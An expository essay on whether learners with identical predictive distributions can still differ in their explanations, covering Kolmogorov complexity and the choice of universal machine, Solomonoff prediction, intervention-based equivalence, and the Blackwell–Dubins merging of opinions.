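# Whether learners that agree on predictions also agree on explanations when they use different description languages

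## What it means to agree on forecasts and on explanations

A learner is any person or program that takes in data and forecasts more of it. Two learners can give identical forecasts and still explain the data differently, using different programs, hidden quantities or causes. This is an old problem in the philosophy of science. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, credit W. V. Quine with making it widely known that models with exactly the same testable consequences can have very different internal structures. Whether agreement on forecasts brings agreement on explanations depends on what counts as the same explanation, as a sequence of six bits can show.

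Two rules could continue the bits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The opposite rule makes the next bit the opposite of the last bit, and the copy rule makes it a copy of the second-to-last bit. Both rules give 0 as the seventh bit, and they agree on every bit after that. In an alternating sequence, the second-to-last bit is the opposite of the last bit, so both rules give the same next bit. That bit continues the alternation, so the same reasoning applies to every later bit.

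If the sixth bit were 0 instead, the record would be 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. The opposite rule would continue it with 1, 0, 1, 0 and the copy rule with 0, 0, 0, 0.

The observables are the quantities that the learners see and forecast, which here are the bits. A learner's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to future observables, given what it has seen. On the unchanged sequence, both rules put probability 1 on strict alternation, so their predictive distributions are the same. Their explanatory structures, meaning whatever in each model produces the forecasts, differ because one model uses negation and the other uses copying. Both models use only observables, but a third explanation adds a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes and that helps explain the observables. This variable is the phase of a hidden clock that alternates between two phases, and each bit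 displays the current phase. If someone tampers with the sixth bit on the display, the clock is unaffected, and the sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1.

Before the change, this three-way disagreement did not appear in the probabilities, because all three explanations give probability 1 to the alternating sequence and 0 to anything else. A forecast from a probability distribution is the probability of the extended record divided by the probability of the record so far, and for 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 that means dividing zero by zero. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that distributions and prediction rules correspond to each other only when every finite sequence has positive probability. When a sequence has probability zero, a rule can still give a forecast that the shared distribution does not determine.

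### Description length and the choice of machine

When several rules fit equally well, a natural policy is to prefer the shortest. Which rule is shortest can depend on the description language, which is the code or programming language in which a learner writes its hypotheses and measures their length. Two learners may well use different description languages.

The standard treatment starts from a universal machine, a computer that can emulate any other computer. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a universal machine U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, trace the exact definition of universality to a 1964 paper by Ray Solomonoff. Under this definition, U is universal if for every machine V there is a fixed string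 v such that U does the same thing with v followed by any program p as V does with p alone. Solomonoff called v the "translation instructions", and its length is the emulation constant.

To prove the invariance theorem, let v be a string that makes U emulate V, and let p be the shortest program for x on V. Then v followed by p makes U print x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of v. If V is universal too, some string u makes V emulate U, so K_V(x) is likewise at most K_U(x) plus the length of u. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the length of the longer of u and v, neither of which depends on x. With emulators of 300 and 500 bits, the shortest descriptions of a million-bit string differ in length by at most 500 bits, or 0.05 per cent of the string's length. For a 200-bit string, the same bound is almost useless because it is larger than the string itself.

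The theorem depends on the emulator being a fixed prefix. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives a universal machine for which the theorem fails. The machine can emulate any other, but only if the user writes the other machine's program in unary, as a row of 1s whose count encodes the program. A 20-bit program takes more than a million 1s, so the extra length needed for emulation grows with the program's length.

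For two given machines the constant is a fixed number. Across all pairs of machines it has no upper bound, because a designer can build any chosen string into the machine, as Delahaye and Zenil (2008) point out in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*. Suppose s is a string of n bits that has no program on U shorter than n bits. Such a string exists because there are 2^n strings of that length and only 2^n − 1 shorter programs. Suppose also that a machine W prints s when its program is the single bit 0, and otherwise strips off a leading 1 and runs the rest as U would. W is universal and can run any of U's programs with one extra bit. But U needs an emulator of at least n − 1 bits to imitate W, because with a shorter one it could print s using fewer than n bits. Since n can be as large as one likes, so can the emulator's minimum length. The same trick can reverse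 which of two strings counts as simpler.

So the order of choices matters. Sterkenburg observes that the string's complexities per bit converge if one fixes two machines and then lets the string grow, but that the gap "can be literally anything" if one picks the machines after fixing the string.

Estimates of the constants for languages that people would really use vary widely. Andrei Kolmogorov, for whom the measure is named, expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. John Tromp later wrote a universal program only 425 bits long. For ordinary programming languages, Bauwens and colleagues guess 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on the size of interpreters on early home computers. They also report that no proposed standard language has caught on. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to avoid the need for a standard language by letting universal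 machines emulate one another at random and giving little weight to those that others rarely reach. But no stable set of weights exists over all machines, and Müller argues that other attempts would fail for the same reason.

The theorem also compares only the lengths of rules, not their content, and for explanations this limit matters more than the size of the constant. Suppose one language has a short instruction for negation, so that the opposite rule takes 10 bits and the copy rule takes 14. Another has a short instruction for copying, so that the copy rule takes 10 bits and the opposite rule takes 14. The shortest rule is 10 bits long in both languages, so the learners agree exactly on how complex the sequence is but choose different rules.

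### Measuring agreement and updating on evidence

Most forecasts are uncertain, so two forecasts can agree more or less closely. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. For a finite list of outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities assigned to each outcome.

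Suppose one learner expects two independent fair bits, so it assigns probability 1/4 to each of 00, 01, 10 and 11. Another expects a fair bit followed by a copy of it, so it assigns 1/2 to 00 and 1/2 to 11. Both give even odds for each bit separately. Their forecasts for the pair differ by 1/4 on each of the four outcomes, and half the sum of these differences is 1/2. They differ by this amount on the event that the two bits match, to which the first learner assigns 1/2 and the second assigns 1. Agreement on each future observable separately is therefore weaker than agreement on sequences of them.

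A learner may also consider several hypotheses at once. In a Bayesian mixture, each hypothesis has a positive weight, the weights sum to at most 1, and the probability of a sequence is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses give it. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

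To illustrate the procedure with noisy versions of the two rules, suppose each rule holds with probability 0.9 at every step, the opening 0, 1 is given, and each rule starts with a weight of 1/2. Both rules assign the same probabilities to the next three bits, 0, 1, 0, so the weights don't change. The sixth bit is 0, which both rules gave a probability of only 0.1, so the weights still don't change. The rules now predict different seventh bits, and the mixture gives even odds. If the seventh bit is 1, the weights become 0.45 for the opposite rule and 0.05 for the copy rule, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. Both rules favour 0 again for the eighth bit, so the seventh is the only one of these bits that gives evidence about which rule is at work.

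Without noise, that observation never occurs. A learner who starts with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 keeps them through a million alternating bits, and so does one who starts with 0.2 and 0.8. The two make the same forecasts throughout, but they still disagree about the rule because they started with different weights.

A learner that forecasts with a weighted mixture of hypotheses can do almost as well as its best hypothesis without ever finding out which one that is. If a hypothesis has weight w, the mixture gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. When forecasts are scored by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the mixture's total score is worse than the hypothesis's by at most log(1/w), however long the sequence. For a weight of 1/2, that is one bit. Solomonoff's predictor, which converges to correct forecasts on any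 source that a computer could simulate, is a mixture of this kind.

### Three standards for the same structure

By the strictest standard, two explanations are the same only if they are the same string of symbols in one language. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, calls this too strict, since adding a comment or a space would make a new algorithm. But requiring only the same outputs is too loose, because it would equate a fast method for finding the lowest-weight network that links a set of points with a brute-force search through every possible network.

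Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that there is no precise notion in between. Their example is Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, which has a version with division and a version with repeated subtraction. For 48 and 18, the division version reaches the answer, 6, after two remainders, and the subtraction version reaches it after four subtractions. The two versions become identical when programmed in the most natural way on a simple machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, because division on that machine is repeated subtraction. People can reasonably disagree about whether the two versions are one algorithm, and the answer may depend on what they want the algorithm for. That is a good reason to work with several standards and to name the one in use.

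Translation is a looser standard, under which two explanations are the same if a function or a short program computes the latent variables of one from those of the other. Wentworth and Lorell state the exact version for two agents with the same predictive distribution, where one agent's latent variable must fully determine the other's. In the approximate version, knowing the first must leave little uncertainty about the second.

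Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the conditional complexity K(x|y) as the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Such a program always exists, since it can ignore y and print x from scratch. A translation from y to x therefore reveals shared structure only if it is much shorter than the shortest program that prints x without y.

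Doubrovinski applies a similar idea to whole programs. The distance between two programs for the same function depends on the chains of translators that lead from one to the other, where every translator must preserve the function of any program it is given. A chain is as complex as its most complex translator, and the distance is the complexity of the least complex chain. A chain cannot copy the new program into the old one as a comment, one character at a time, and then make the comment the active part. That last step is not allowed because on other programs it would activate a comment that computes something else, and no general procedure can check for this. Doubrovinski proves that for every computable function these distances have no upper bound, so programs with identical outputs can be arbitrarily far apart.

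Some translations hold only under certain conditions. A learner who follows the opposite rule has to remember the last bit, and a learner who follows the copy rule has to remember the last two. The last two bits always determine the last bit, and as long as the sequence alternates, we can also recover the last two from the last bit by writing its opposite and then the bit itself. After the change to the sixth bit, this method gives 1, 0, but the copy-rule learner remembers 0, 0.

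That failure motivates the remaining standard, which requires the same answers about interventions or changed conditions. An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) describes two models that are observationally equivalent, meaning that they give the same probabilities to every possible observation. Setting one variable to 3 leaves the average of another variable at 0 in the first model but moves it to 1.5 in the second.

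The verdict depends on which interventions are on the list. If someone sets the fifth bit to 1 as well as the sixth to 0, the opposite rule and the copy rule agree again, and only the clock stands apart:

| Explanation | No change | Sixth bit set to 0 | Fifth bit set to 1, sixth to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of the last bit | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Copy from two places back | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
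| Hidden clock | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) builds this dependence into its definition of equivalence. It gives each intervention a score that rises with its departure from the observed state, and counts two models as equivalent up to a limit if they predict the same results for every permitted intervention within that limit. The paper also proves that passive data cannot replace intervention. Among the models that fit the observations, some pair disagrees on the largest share of permitted interventions. In the worst case, a learner that only observes will, in expectation, answer at least half that share wrongly. More observational data lowers this minimum only by ruling out models, and no amount of it can distinguish models that differ only in situations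 that never arise without intervention.

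## Two Solomonoff predictors on two machines

Solomonoff's predictor gives some weight to every pattern that a program can produce. Two learners who use it therefore consider the same hypotheses and differ only in the universal machine each uses to measure program length. If a computer could simulate the source of the data, their forecasts converge, but they may never agree on which program produced the data.

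### Random programs on a monotone machine

The predictor runs on a monotone machine, which reads its input and writes its output one bit at a time and cannot erase what it has written. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) defines the Solomonoff prior by feeding fair coin flips to a universal machine of this kind. The prior of a string x on machine U, written M_U(x), is the probability that U's output begins with x.

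A program is minimal for x if it makes U write output that starts with x and no shorter beginning of the program does. A given run of n coin flips has probability 2^−n, so M_U(x) is the sum of 2^−n over all minimal programs for x, where n is each program's length. If a string had just three minimal programs, of 3, 5 and 5 bits, its prior probability would be 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32, or 3/16. On a universal machine every string has infinitely many minimal programs, but the short ones contribute most. After seeing x, the learner assigns probability M_U(x1)/M_U(x) to the next bit being 1.

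The forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to slightly less than 1. On some inputs, U writes x and then either stops or runs forever without writing more. The probability of these inputs counts towards x but not towards x0 or x1. A function that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove that every Solomonoff prior loses some probability after every string. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes two remedies, rescaling the forecasts so that they add up to 1 and treating the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends.

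No program can calculate M_U(x) to a chosen accuracy. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add 2^−n to a total whenever it finds another minimal program of n bits. This total rises towards M_U(x), but the computer can't calculate how far below M_U(x) it still is.

### Why the forecasts converge

Suppose a computable source μ generates the bits, and let μ(x) be the probability that they begin with x. Let k_U be the length of the shortest string that makes U convert the coin flips that follow it into bits with μ's probabilities. The first k_U flips produce this string with probability 2^−k_U, so M_U(x) is at least 2^−k_U times μ(x) for every x. This property is called dominance, and the convergence proof depends on it.

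Hutter reports a bound that Solomonoff published in 1978 on the total error of a learner predicting data from a distribution μ. The error at each step is the squared difference between the learner's probability of a 0 and the true probability, averaged over the histories that μ can produce. Over infinitely many steps, these errors add up to at most ½ ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. Leaving the constant aside, the limit is about 0.35 per bit of the program, or about 35 for a 100-bit program. Dividing the total by ε² limits the expected number of steps on which the forecast is wrong by more than ε. With the 100-bit program, the learner should be wrong by more than 0.1 on at most about 3,500 steps, though the bound does not fix when those steps come.

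By dominance, ln(μ(x)/M_U(x)) is at most k_U ln 2 for every string x. Both probabilities are products of one-step forecasts, so the expected logarithm is a sum of one-step terms. Each term measures how far the learner's forecast is from the true one, and by a standard inequality it is at least twice the squared difference. The total error is therefore at most (k_U ln 2)/2. Since k_U exceeds K(μ) by at most a constant, Solomonoff's bound follows.

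Let a second learner use a machine V. If a and b are the two learners' forecasts and m is the true probability, then (a − b)² is at most 2(a − m)² + 2(b − m)². The expected squared gap between the forecasts, summed over all steps, is at most ln 2 · (k_U + k_V). For a source that takes 100 bits to describe on U and 600 on V, this bound is about 485. An infinite sum of squared gaps can be finite only if the gaps shrink to zero, so the two forecasts converge with probability 1 when μ generates the data.

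### Where the forecasts can still differ

Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions. Sterkenburg reports that for any two Solomonoff predictors there are infinite sequences on which their forecasts never converge to each other. No computer can generate such a sequence, because both predictors would converge to the truth on a computable one. Hutter uses a much smaller mixture to show that the exceptions can include random sequences. The mixture contains two coins, which land 1 with probabilities 1/4 and 1/2. A sequence counts as random for a coin if the mixture's probability for its opening bits never exceeds some fixed multiple of the coin's probability for them. Some sequences are random for both coins. The mixture's forecasts cannot converge to both 1/4 and 1/2, so on such a sequence they fail to converge to at least one coin's probability, even though the sequence is random for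 that coin.

As with complexities, the probabilities that two learners give to a string can differ by an arbitrarily large factor if one picks the machines after seeing the string. In Müller's example, an ordinary machine gives a string of a million coin flips a probability of about 2^−1,000,000, while a machine with the string built in gives it more than 1/2.

For two machines fixed in advance, the ratio between the probabilities they assign to a sequence is bounded. If U needs 500 bits to emulate V, then M_U(x) is at least 2^−500 times M_V(x). Over a million bits, that averages to a factor of about 1.00035 per bit. Sterkenburg points out that this bound does not guarantee that the forecasts converge on every sequence. If one learner alternated forever between giving the actual next bit twice the other's probability and half of it, the overall ratio would stay bounded but the forecasts would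 never agree.

Early forecasts can differ too, even on simple sequences. Neth compares a natural machine, on which a program for endless zeros is shorter than one that switches to ones after ten zeros, with a "gruesome" machine, on which the switching program is shorter. The name alludes to Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things already observed if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Suppose the switching program is 20 bits shorter on the gruesome machine, and ignore all other programs. After ten zeros, a learner using that machine expects a 1 at odds of about a million to one. An eleventh zero rules out the program, but the same machine may have another short program that switches after twenty. The error bound limits how often this can happen on any one machine, but no single limit holds for all machines, because the program for endless zeros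 can be arbitrarily long, depending on the machine.

### Odds that no data can move

Forecasts converge because data shift weight towards hypotheses that forecast well, but data cannot change the relative weight of two programs that make the same forecasts. Let p and q be two such programs, with lengths |p| and |q|. After observing x, the learner's weight for p is its prior weight, 2^−|p|, times the probability that p gives to x, divided by M_U(x). The weight for q has the same form. Since p and q give x the same probability, that probability and M_U(x) both cancel in the ratio of the weights. The posterior odds of p against q are therefore 2^(|q| − |p|), the same as the prior odds, whatever x was.

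Suppose that, of the two rules for the alternating sequence, the opposite rule has a 30-bit program on U and the copy rule has a 40-bit one. The learner on U then favours the opposite rule by 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If the lengths are reversed on V, the learner there favours the copy rule by the same odds. These odds stay the same however many alternating bits the learners see. Yet each machine has a 30-bit program for the sequence, so the squared differences between the two learners' forecasts sum to at most about 42, however long the sequence runs.

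The noisy versions of the rules from earlier would end the deadlock, because each bit on which the rules disagree multiplies the odds by 9 in one direction or the other. With the same ten-bit difference in length, the learner on V starts at 1,024 to 1 against the opposite rule. Once the bits favouring that rule outnumber those against it by four, the odds are about 6.4 to 1 in its favour. If the two rules made the same forecasts, no data would shift the odds, and even a weak prior preference would last for ever.

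So far each rule has had one program, but every rule actually has infinitely many, since a programmer can add idle instructions or take a roundabout route. The learner's weight for a rule is the sum of 2^−n over all its programs, where n is a program's length in bits, and this can change the odds. If the copy rule has one 40-bit program on U and 2,046 programs of 41 bits, their total weight is 2^−30, the same as that of a single 30-bit program. If the opposite rule has only its 30-bit program, the learner no longer prefers it. The new odds stay fixed, as the old ones did, because each observation multiplies every term in both sums by the same factor.

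For single strings, the extra programs make at most a constant difference. Müller cites the standard result that the length of a string's shortest program is within a constant of −log₂ of the string's total probability, so a string with very many long programs must also have a short one. The same reasoning extends to rules if some procedure can list the programs that belong to each rule, but the constant could still easily exceed ten bits.

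The odds between the rules also depend on which rule each program is counted under, which is unclear for a program that uses the opposite rule at odd steps and the copy rule at even steps. The forecasts do not depend on this choice, because they use only the total weight of all programs that produce the same bits.

### When a difference in length survives a change of machine

If rule A's shortest program is shorter than rule B's by a large enough margin on machine U, it is also shorter on machine V. Let these programs have lengths of a and b bits on U. As before, v makes U emulate V, and u makes V emulate U. The proof of the invariance theorem also applies to rules, so on V, A's shortest program has at most a + |u| bits and B's has at least b − |v|.

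On V, B is therefore longer than A by at least (b − a) − (|u| + |v|), so A stays shorter if the difference on U is larger than the two emulation constants combined. With emulators of 300 and 500 bits, a difference of 1,000 bits on U leaves at least 200 bits on V, so both learners favour A's shortest program by at least 2^200 to 1. Under this inequality, a ten-bit difference on U could become ten bits in B's favour on V whenever the emulators total 20 bits or more, and the estimates for real languages are far higher.

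*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives a similar limit for hypotheses that are whole probability distributions. If every distribution's complexity differs by at most c bits between the machines, then each distribution's prior weight on one machine is at most 4^c times its weight on the other. The paper applies this bound to a predictor that has learned to imitate U's mixture and then faces sources drawn from V's prior. The predictor keeps a performance guarantee of the same form, but with the imitation error multiplied by a factor of order 4^c. With c = 500, that factor is about 10^301, which is finite, as the theory requires, but would make the guarantee useless for any realistic error.

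The argument about lengths also depends on treating an emulator followed by a program as the same explanation as the program alone. The two differ as strings of symbols, but there is a stronger case for calling them the same if the test is what happens under intervention. An emulator must work for every program, so it cannot carry out U's negation instruction by copying the second-to-last bit, even though copying would give the right output for an alternating sequence. If someone sets the sixth bit to 0 in the emulated memory, the emulated opposite rule continues with 1, 0, 1, 0, as it does on U. People usually judge software this way and regard a program as the same program whichever processor runs it.

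However, a 300-bit emulator is ten times as long as a 30-bit rule. A learner who treats every working part of a program as a claim about the world would have to believe in a hidden copy of machine U. Someone who rejects emulated programs for this reason can no longer use the argument about lengths, because nothing then limits how long A's shortest program on V might be.

### One predictor written as many mixtures

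Even on a single machine, the forecasts do not determine the hypotheses' weights. Every program for U is a code word naming a monotone machine, followed by input for that machine. Wood and colleagues use this to rewrite the Solomonoff prior as a Bayesian mixture. The hypotheses are the semimeasures that the named machines produce from coin flips, and each n-bit code word adds 2^−n to the weight of its machine's semimeasure.

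They also prove that, conversely, any mixture that gives positive weight to all these semimeasures is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, provided that a computer can approximate the weights from below. They build the machine by splitting each weight into powers of 1/2 and creating a code word for each. A hypothesis with weight 3/8, for example, gets a 2-bit and a 3-bit code word, because 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Choosing a universal machine therefore amounts to choosing prior weights.

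Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, shows that the same predictor has many different sets of weights over the same list of hypotheses. The list contains hypotheses that are themselves mixtures of others. One can therefore lower the weights of individual hypotheses and make up the loss by giving more weight to a suitable mixture. A list of four sources is enough to show the effect:

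| Hypothesis | First learner's weight | Second learner's weight |
|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| A coin that lands 1 nine times in ten | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| A draw that picks the fair coin with probability 0.9, otherwise the biased one | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| A draw that picks the fair coin with probability 0.1, otherwise the biased one | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Both learners give the fair coin a total probability of 1/2, so their forecasts are identical from the first bit onwards. But the first learner initially favours the plain fair coin over the plain biased coin by 9 to 1, and the second favours the biased coin by 9 to 1. New data multiply both learners' odds by the same factor, so the odds always differ by a factor of 81. The learners agree on the probability that the fair coin is in use, but disagree about whether a draw selected it.

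The coin that feeds the machine can also be changed. Sterkenburg proves that replacing the fair coin with any computable source leaves the class of predictors exactly the same, provided that the source gives no single infinite sequence positive probability. With a biased coin, programs of equal length can have different weights. If the coin lands 1 nine times in ten, the input 1111111111 has probability of about 0.35, while 0000000000 has a probability of one in ten billion. Still, some universal machine fed by this coin makes exactly the forecasts that U makes with a fair one, and even a machine that is not universal can make them.

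These results weaken a common view that the predictor formalises Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg argues that the preference for short programs may belong to one way of writing the predictor down rather than to the predictor itself. Hutter argued in a 2005 book that weights of 2^−K(i), where K(i) is the complexity of a hypothesis's index, are the best possible, because no other permitted weights can exceed them by more than a constant factor. But every universal mixture can be rewritten with weights that have this property, so the property gives no reason to prefer one mixture over another.

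The convergence proof needs only dominance, which does not depend on how one writes the predictor. Wood and colleagues construct predictors that dominate every hypothesis but are not the Solomonoff prior of any machine. A learner can still commit to machine U and a fair coin, which gives it definite odds between programs, but nobody could infer that commitment from its forecasts.

### Predictors that a computer can run

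The convergence result covers predictors that no computer can run. Defenders of these predictors cite convergence when critics object that the forecasts depend on the machine, and cite computable approximations when critics object that nobody can compute the forecasts. Neth argues that these replies conflict, because different approximations need not converge with one another.

The argument uses a construction by Hilary Putnam. For any computable forecasting method, he defines a sequence that starts with 0 and continues with whichever bit the method gives the lower probability, or 0 when the probabilities are equal. A computer can generate this sequence, but the method gives each later bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the infinite sequence probability zero. Another computable method may give the same sequence positive probability. In that case, the theorem that guarantees convergence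 does not apply, because the two methods differ on which outcomes have probability zero.

For example, consider a learner that always forecasts a fair coin. Putnam's construction then yields endless zeros, to which this learner gives probability zero. A second learner starts with half its weight on endless zeros and half on the fair coin. After ten zeros, the second learner gives endless zeros a probability of 1,024/1,025, while the first still gives them zero. As the zeros continue, the distance between their predictive distributions approaches 1, the largest possible.

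Sterkenburg observes that any computable prediction method, even one that always forecasts a fair coin, counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor for some universal machine and some limit on computing resources. Neth argues that if all acceptable approximations had to agree on which events have positive probability, they would all exclude some of the same computable sequences, although the appeal of Solomonoff's predictor was that it excludes none.

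A defender can also say that a learner's real probabilities are the uncomputable ones and that the approximation is only a tool for reporting them. Neth grants that this would solve the problem for a learner who could hold such probabilities, but doubts that any physical agent can. The dilemma removes the guarantee that approximations will converge, but does not show that sensible ones will diverge. Even so, for learners that a computer can run, the choice of machine may affect forecasts permanently as well as explanations, so a good reason to prefer one machine would be valuable.

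### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to base such a reason on how hard contrived machines are to emulate. The machine with a million coin flips built in needs only one extra bit to emulate an ordinary machine, but an ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate the contrived one. After reading one bit, a universal machine processes the rest of its input as some other machine would, so random input produces a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each universal machine, that share could serve as the machine's weight, and contrived machines would get very little weight.

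The walk has no stable shares, because it can move away and never return. Müller constructs an endless series of universal machines in which the walk moves from the first to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with 3/4, from the third to the fourth with 7/8, and so on. The chance of following the series forever is the product of these probabilities, about 0.29.

Some smaller collections of machines do have stable weights. In one of them, every machine switches to a fixed machine whenever a certain word appears in the input. But the weights depend on the choice of word and fixed machine.

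Renaming outputs is a more general obstacle. If a universal machine is changed to print ten zeros and ten ones wherever it would have printed twenty zeros, and the reverse, it is still a universal machine. Weights based on emulation must be equal for the original and the changed machine. But there are infinitely many ways to rename outputs, and infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to 1. Müller interprets renaming as a change in which objects the strings describe, and argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on machines will meet the same ambiguity. This broader claim is a plausible argument from the result about random walks, which is a theorem.

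Averaging over machines does not avoid the choice of machine either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a learner who spreads weight over all universal machines makes the same forecasts as a learner who uses some single machine.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) instead proposes that people agree on a minimal machine as a Schelling point, a choice they can coordinate on because it stands out. They could still write in their preferred languages by including interpreters in their background information. This keeps the constants in the paper's theorems small and makes explicit how much background information each person uses. But the paper acknowledges that the agreed machine together with a finite amount of background information is equivalent to some other universal machine. Two people with different interpreters could therefore still assign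 reversed odds to the opposite rule and the copy rule, though each could see which part of the other's background was responsible.

Sterkenburg doubts that the theory can favour one machine over another, because every Solomonoff predictor has the universal reliability that is supposed to justify the method. An argument for the most natural machine would have to come from outside the theory, and would look much like an argument for a particular assumption about the data.

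*Realism about the external world* (2026) accepts the dependence on machines and counts as a prediction only what holds on every universal machine. It treats the machines as mathematical aids for defining the probabilities, which can also be defined without them. The theory predicts that a long run of 1s or of alternating bits will probably continue, because the probability that the pattern continues approaches 1 on every machine. It does not predict the odds between the opposite rule and the copy rule, because those differ between U and V.

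## Two Bayesians whose opinions merge

The convergence of two Solomonoff predictors is a special case of a theorem about Bayesian learners. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two learners who see the same data come to agree about the whole observable future if neither rules out anything the other considers possible. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums this up as agreement among all rational agents who are "not too opinionated" and share enough data. But the theorem covers only events in the observable sequence, so the learners may still disagree about a latent variable or the effects of an intervention, however much data they share.

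### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Let P and Q be the probabilities that two learners assign to events in an infinite sequence of observations. An event may concern one observation, such as a 1 at step 50, or the whole sequence, such as the frequency of 1s approaching one half. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if Q(A) = 0 for every event A with P(A) = 0. This means the first learner rules out no event that the second considers possible.

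Let dₙ be the total variation distance between the two learners' forecasts for the entire future after they observe x₁, …, xₙ. By the theorem, if Q ≪ P, then dₙ → 0 with Q-probability 1. The second learner is therefore certain that their forecasts will merge. If P ≪ Q as well, both learners are certain of it.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives a proof based on the ratio Zₙ = Q(x₁…xₙ)/P(x₁…xₙ), which measures how strongly the data so far favour the second learner. Under P, the expected value of the next ratio equals the current one, so Zₙ, which is never negative, converges with probability 1 to a limit Z. Because Q ≪ P, Z converts the first learner's probabilities into the second's, with Q(A) equal to the integral of Z over the event A with respect to P. For forecasts made after n observations, the conversion factor is Z/Zₙ, and dₙ is half the average distance of this factor from 1.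 Z is positive with Q-probability 1, so Z/Zₙ tends to 1. The rest of the proof shows that the average distance also tends to 0, despite rare, very large values of Z.

The theorem guarantees that the distance will vanish but gives no rate, and merging can be slow. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who starts with a probability of 1/9 for heads and an optimist who starts with 8/9, both watching a coin with a true bias of 0.65. After 600 flips their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about 0.01, but dₙ is still 0.23, down from 0.99. In another simulation, which draws 80 biases from the sceptic's prior, the average distance is still 0.30 after 2,000 flips. Merging is slowest for biases near zero, which the optimist initially considers extremely unlikely.

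The condition is also close to necessary. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, prove that if P gives every finite record positive probability and merges with Q, then Q ≪ P. They also show that the merging theorem depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Under this rule, the probabilities of finite records determine the probabilities of all other events. Without it, two opinions can agree on every finite record and still disagree about some event in the infinite sequence. A mixture of two such opinions gives positive probability to every event that either of them does, but no data can shift weight between them, so the mixture merges with neither.

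### When one learner rules out what the other allows

In the simplest case where opinions fail to merge, one learner is certain that a coin's probability of heads is 0.30 and the other is certain that it is 0.75. Neither ever changes its forecast, so their probabilities of heads on the next toss always differ by 0.45, and dₙ always equals 1 because each learner is certain of a long-run frequency that the other considers impossible.

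Forecasts for the next observation can converge while dₙ stays at 1. Suppose both learners expect independent observations from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One always centres the curve on 0, and the other centres it on 2/√m at step m. By step 10,000 the centres are 0.02 apart. But the differences add up over an infinite future, and QuantEcon shows that dₙ equals 1 at every step. If the second learner used 2/m instead, the differences would shrink fast enough for the learners to merge. Merging here requires the squared differences between the centres to have a finite sum.

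For such cases, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied weak merging. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes both weak merging and the original, strong form. Weak merging requires agreement only about any fixed number of upcoming observations. It follows if the ratio Zₙ eventually changes by a factor close to 1 at each step, even if the ratio goes to zero. Strong merging requires the ratio to converge to a positive value. A still weaker form, due to Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky, allows disagreements that become negligible when averaged over time.

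A learner with a uniform prior over a coin's bias merges weakly, but not strongly, with someone who knows the bias, whatever it is. If the bias is 0.65, the informed learner is certain that the long-run frequency will be exactly 0.65, while the other still gives that event probability zero after any number of flips. No finite record of flips could show whether this event occurred, so weak merging is enough for most purposes.

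The condition also excludes learners who differ very little. Vovk (2024), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, describes two forecasters who agree about everything except two events. For each event, one forecaster gives a probability of one in a million and the other rules it out. Vovk replaces the condition with a betting game. A sceptic starts with one unit of play money against each forecaster, bets at the odds that their probabilities imply, and may never go into debt. Vovk proves that the sceptic has a strategy which guarantees that either the forecasts for the whole future converge or the sceptic's capital against at least one forecaster grows without limit.

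Against the forecasters who are certain of 0.30 and 0.75, this strategy multiplies the geometric mean of the two capitals by 1/(√(0.30 × 0.75) + √(0.70 × 0.25)), or about 1.12, on every flip, whatever the coin shows. After 100 flips the geometric mean is about 85,000, so the sceptic has won at least that much from one of the two. If two forecasters keep disagreeing about observables, the sceptic can therefore discredit at least one of them. The next two examples involve disagreements on which no such bet is possible.

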